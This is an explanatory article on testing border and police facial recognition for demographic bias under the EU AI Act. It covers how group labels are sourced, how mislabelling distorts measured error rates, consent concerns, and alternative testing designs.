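According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, live facial recognition that identifies people at a border crossing point is high-risk under the AI Act, but the verification of travel documents is not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also place one-to-one verification outside the high-risk class, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with the image on the passport chip. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

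The table applies these classifications to the two versions of the permission.

| Organisation and system | Article 10(5) | Article 4a | Duty to look for bias under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a border watchlist search | Yes | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Border authority that uses the search | No | Yes | Article 4a creates none |
| Developer of a passport gate | No | Yes | Article 4a creates none |
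| Border authority that uses the gate | No | Yes | Article 4a creates none |

A border authority can therefore rely on Article 4a for both kinds of check. It also counts as a provider if it develops its own system. High-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply with the Act by August 2030. A separate transitional rule covers the EU's large databases.

Article 4a of the AI Act allows the developer of a passport gate and the border authority to use data such as ethnicity to look for differences in error rates between groups. It does not require them to look, even though a gate's false match rate can be a hundred times as high for one group as for another. A British public body running such gates would have to take reasonable steps to find out whether there was a difference.

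The ban on access by other parties could also make independent testing difficult. NIST's study was possible because three US agencies gave their photographs to a separate laboratory. A European laboratory could not rely on Article 4a to receive labelled photographs in the same way, and the article doesn't specify whether a contractor working for the authority counts as another party. The authority could avoid the problem by running the test on its own computers and publishing only the error rates. An outside expert could write the test plan and inspect the totals without seeing the photographs.

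Article 4a also doesn't supply the labels. Passports record sex, age and nationality, but an authority would have to get ethnic origin from somewhere else.

### Where group labels come from

| Source of the label | Example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Volunteers in the NPL and US Homeland Security tests | The choice of categories, and people who decline to answer |
| Country of birth | NIST's visa and border photographs | Migration, and several ethnic groups within one country |
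| Measured skin tone | Homeland Security's volunteer tests | Lighting and tanning; people of unrelated origins can share a tone |
| An official's judgement | The "white north European" alerts in South Wales, presumably | The official's assumptions, especially about people of mixed origin |
| Inference by software | The synthetic faces of Cuellar and colleagues | Mistakes that cluster in poor photographs |

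Self-description suits a test for discrimination because it respects how people see themselves. But a category may mean different things in different countries. A border agency that applied NPL's low miss rates for Asian volunteers to Chinese or Vietnamese travellers would be relying only on the shared label, because the volunteers were mostly of South Asian origin. People can also decline to answer, and if those who have had trouble with the police or at borders do so more often, the test will leave out some of the people who most need to be included.

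Country of birth is already in the records, so nobody has to ask for it or guess. NIST reduced the error from using it as a proxy for ethnicity by leaving out countries with a lot of immigration, such as France. A European agency that used country of birth for its own citizens would put most people of Somali, Turkish and French descent born in Paris into one group.

Skin tone has the advantage that it can be measured physically. A reading from an instrument held against the skin is more reliable than an estimate from a photograph, which varies with exposure. Skin tone is relevant to misses, which depend partly on exposure, but results from Krishnapriya and colleagues suggest that it is a poorer guide to false matches.

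An official can judge a person's ethnicity, or software can infer it, without the person taking part, so testers can use either method on any collection, including video of a crowd. But both methods give people an ethnic label without their knowledge, which is part of what the GDPR is meant to prevent. The software would also need testing. The European Commission treats systems intended to infer sensitive characteristics from biometric data as generally high-risk, so software used to find bias in a passport gate could face stricter rules than the gate itself.

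### How wrong labels hide a difference

Suppose the FPIR is 0.1% for group A and 1% for group B, a tenfold difference. The groups are the same size, and 10% of the people in each have the other group's label. The measured rates are then

- group A: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%
- group B: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.91%

The tenfold difference has shrunk to 4.8-fold, though the software is the same and the tester has counted every error correctly.

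Wrong labels distort a small group's results more than a large group's. If a test of 10,000 people includes 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 10% of each group again have the wrong label, then 900 members of A and 900 members of B are labelled B. Half of the people labelled B therefore belong to A, and the measured rate for B falls from 1% to 0.55%.

The false match rate (FMR) in one-to-one comparisons behaves differently, because a pair counts as same-group only if both people have the same label. In the following example, the FMR is 10 per million within group A, 100 per million within group B and 1 per million between the groups.

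| | True FMR per million | Equal groups, 10% mislabelled | B is a tenth of the people, 10% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within group A | 10 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Within group B | 100 | 81 | 28 |
| Ratio, B to A | 10 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

When the groups are the same size, the ratio hardly changes. Most of the wrongly labelled pairs contain one person from each group, and these pairs rarely match, so they lower both rates. When B is small, three-quarters of the pairs labelled B contain at least one person from A, and the tenfold difference shrinks to a ratio of 2.9, which could easily pass for a modest difference in a supplier's report.

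A tester who knows how often the labels are wrong can partly correct for this. In the search example with equal groups, the measured gap of 0.72 percentage points is 80% of the true gap of 0.9, so dividing the measured gap by 0.8 gives the true one. The tester could ask a sample of people to describe themselves and compare their answers with the labels to estimate the share that are wrong.

The correction works only if labelling mistakes are unrelated to recognition errors. Software that infers ethnicity from a photograph may break this condition, because a dark or blurred picture can cause both kinds of error. Suppose a system misses 20 of 1,000 white people and 20 of 1,000 Black people. The labelling software wrongly labels 50 underexposed pictures of white people as Black, and the system missed ten of those 50. The measured miss rate is then 1.1% for white people and 2.9% for Black people,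 so the wrong labels have created a difference rather than hidden one.

### Consent, misuse and racial categories

The people in NIST's test photographs had applied for a visa or an immigration benefit, crossed a border or come into contact with the police. They did not provide their pictures to help test software. Many could not have refused without giving up the visa or the journey, and people under arrest have even less choice.

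Defenders of such tests can reply that only totals leave the laboratory and that the test changes nothing for the person in the picture. People from groups with high error rates may also benefit if the test leads to better software. These are good answers to the claim that the test harms people, but they don't show that the people pictured agreed to it. The objection about consent is especially strong for British custody images, because police had no right to keep some of them.

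Once a database has an ethnicity field, an agency can also misuse it to filter searches or decide whom to check, whatever the field's original purpose. Withholding labels from testers does not prevent discrimination, since agents in Minnesota stopped people because of their ethnicity without such a field. But a labelled database would let an agency select people by ethnicity on a much larger scale, without an officer having to look at them.

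Other critics object to the categories. A test that divides people into Black, white and Asian can make these look like natural divisions, and someone whose parents belong to two different categories doesn't fit well into either. A tester could avoid categories by measuring how unevenly errors fall on individuals. This would show that three people caused all seven false alerts in NPL's test of Corsight's software, but not whether people of one ethnic origin were at greater risk. A test for discrimination has to use some categories, even if they are imperfect, because discrimination law deals with groups.

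Testing on the public without labels also raises problems of consent. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* describes research by Karen Yeung and her co-author Li on police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They argue that the word "trial" is misleading for the ten London deployments, because police were looking for wanted people, some of whom faced real arrest. Police also made no attempt to assess adverse effects. Yeung still considers tests in real conditions important for learning how the technology performs.

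In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) argues that bans and moratoria prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed for safeguards against bias. He cites two independent audits as a benefit of letting police use face recognition. The South Wales deployments weaken his argument. Dozens of them produced 290 reviewed alerts but no usable comparison between demographic groups, because the force had not designed them to produce one. NPL got its comparison from five deployments by sending volunteers through them. Real deployments can supply realistic crowds and cameras, but without a test plan, the force would not have learned much about bias from more of them.

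### What the alternatives cost

**Paid volunteers** can consent, describe their own ethnicity and walk past the cameras an agency uses. But they are few and cooperative, and their reference photographs are often new. Telling a success rate of 98% from one of 99% takes about 2,300 people per group, so a test of six groups would need about 13,800 volunteers. Volunteers also don't remove the need for other people's photographs. NPL searched for its volunteers among real custody images of people who had not volunteered. Replacing those images with photographs of a few thousand consenting people would make false matches too rare to compare at the thresholds police use.

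**Separate custody of the labels** protects them without making the test population less like the real one. One team holds the photographs under random codes and runs the comparisons. Another holds the same codes with the ethnicity labels but no photographs. The first team sends a list of the codes that produced errors, and the second returns only the number of errors and the total for each group. If the second team withholds totals for very small groups, nobody can work out an individual's label from the results. This method does not address consent, and its protection is incomplete because anyone who sees the photographs can guess many people's ethnicity. To satisfy Article 4a, both teams would probably have to work for the same organisation.

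**Deletion after testing** also allows a test on real travellers or suspects, but each sample can be used only once. When the supplier updates the algorithm, the agency needs a new sample, and the results may change because the people are different. Suppose a group's miss rate is 2% in a sample of 1,000 people, and an update halves it to 1%. With a new sample of 1,000, the tester would fail to detect the improvement about half the time. With the same people, the tester could count those the old version missed and the new one found. NPL could compare Cognitec's algorithm directly with Idemia's because it had kept its volunteers' photographs. An agency could partly avoid this problem by running both the old and new versions on each new sample before deleting it, provided the supplier keeps the old version available.

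**Synthetic faces** need no labels from real people, because the tester chooses the ancestry of each face when generating it. They are the least similar to real use, since even the ranking of the groups only roughly matched that from real photographs in the 2026 forensic comparison. The question of consent mostly shifts to the real people whose photographs the image generator learned from. Under Article 4a, an agency that wants to use real photographs must first show that synthetic ones would not be effective. It should have little difficulty showing this for error rates in its own gates or on its own cameras.
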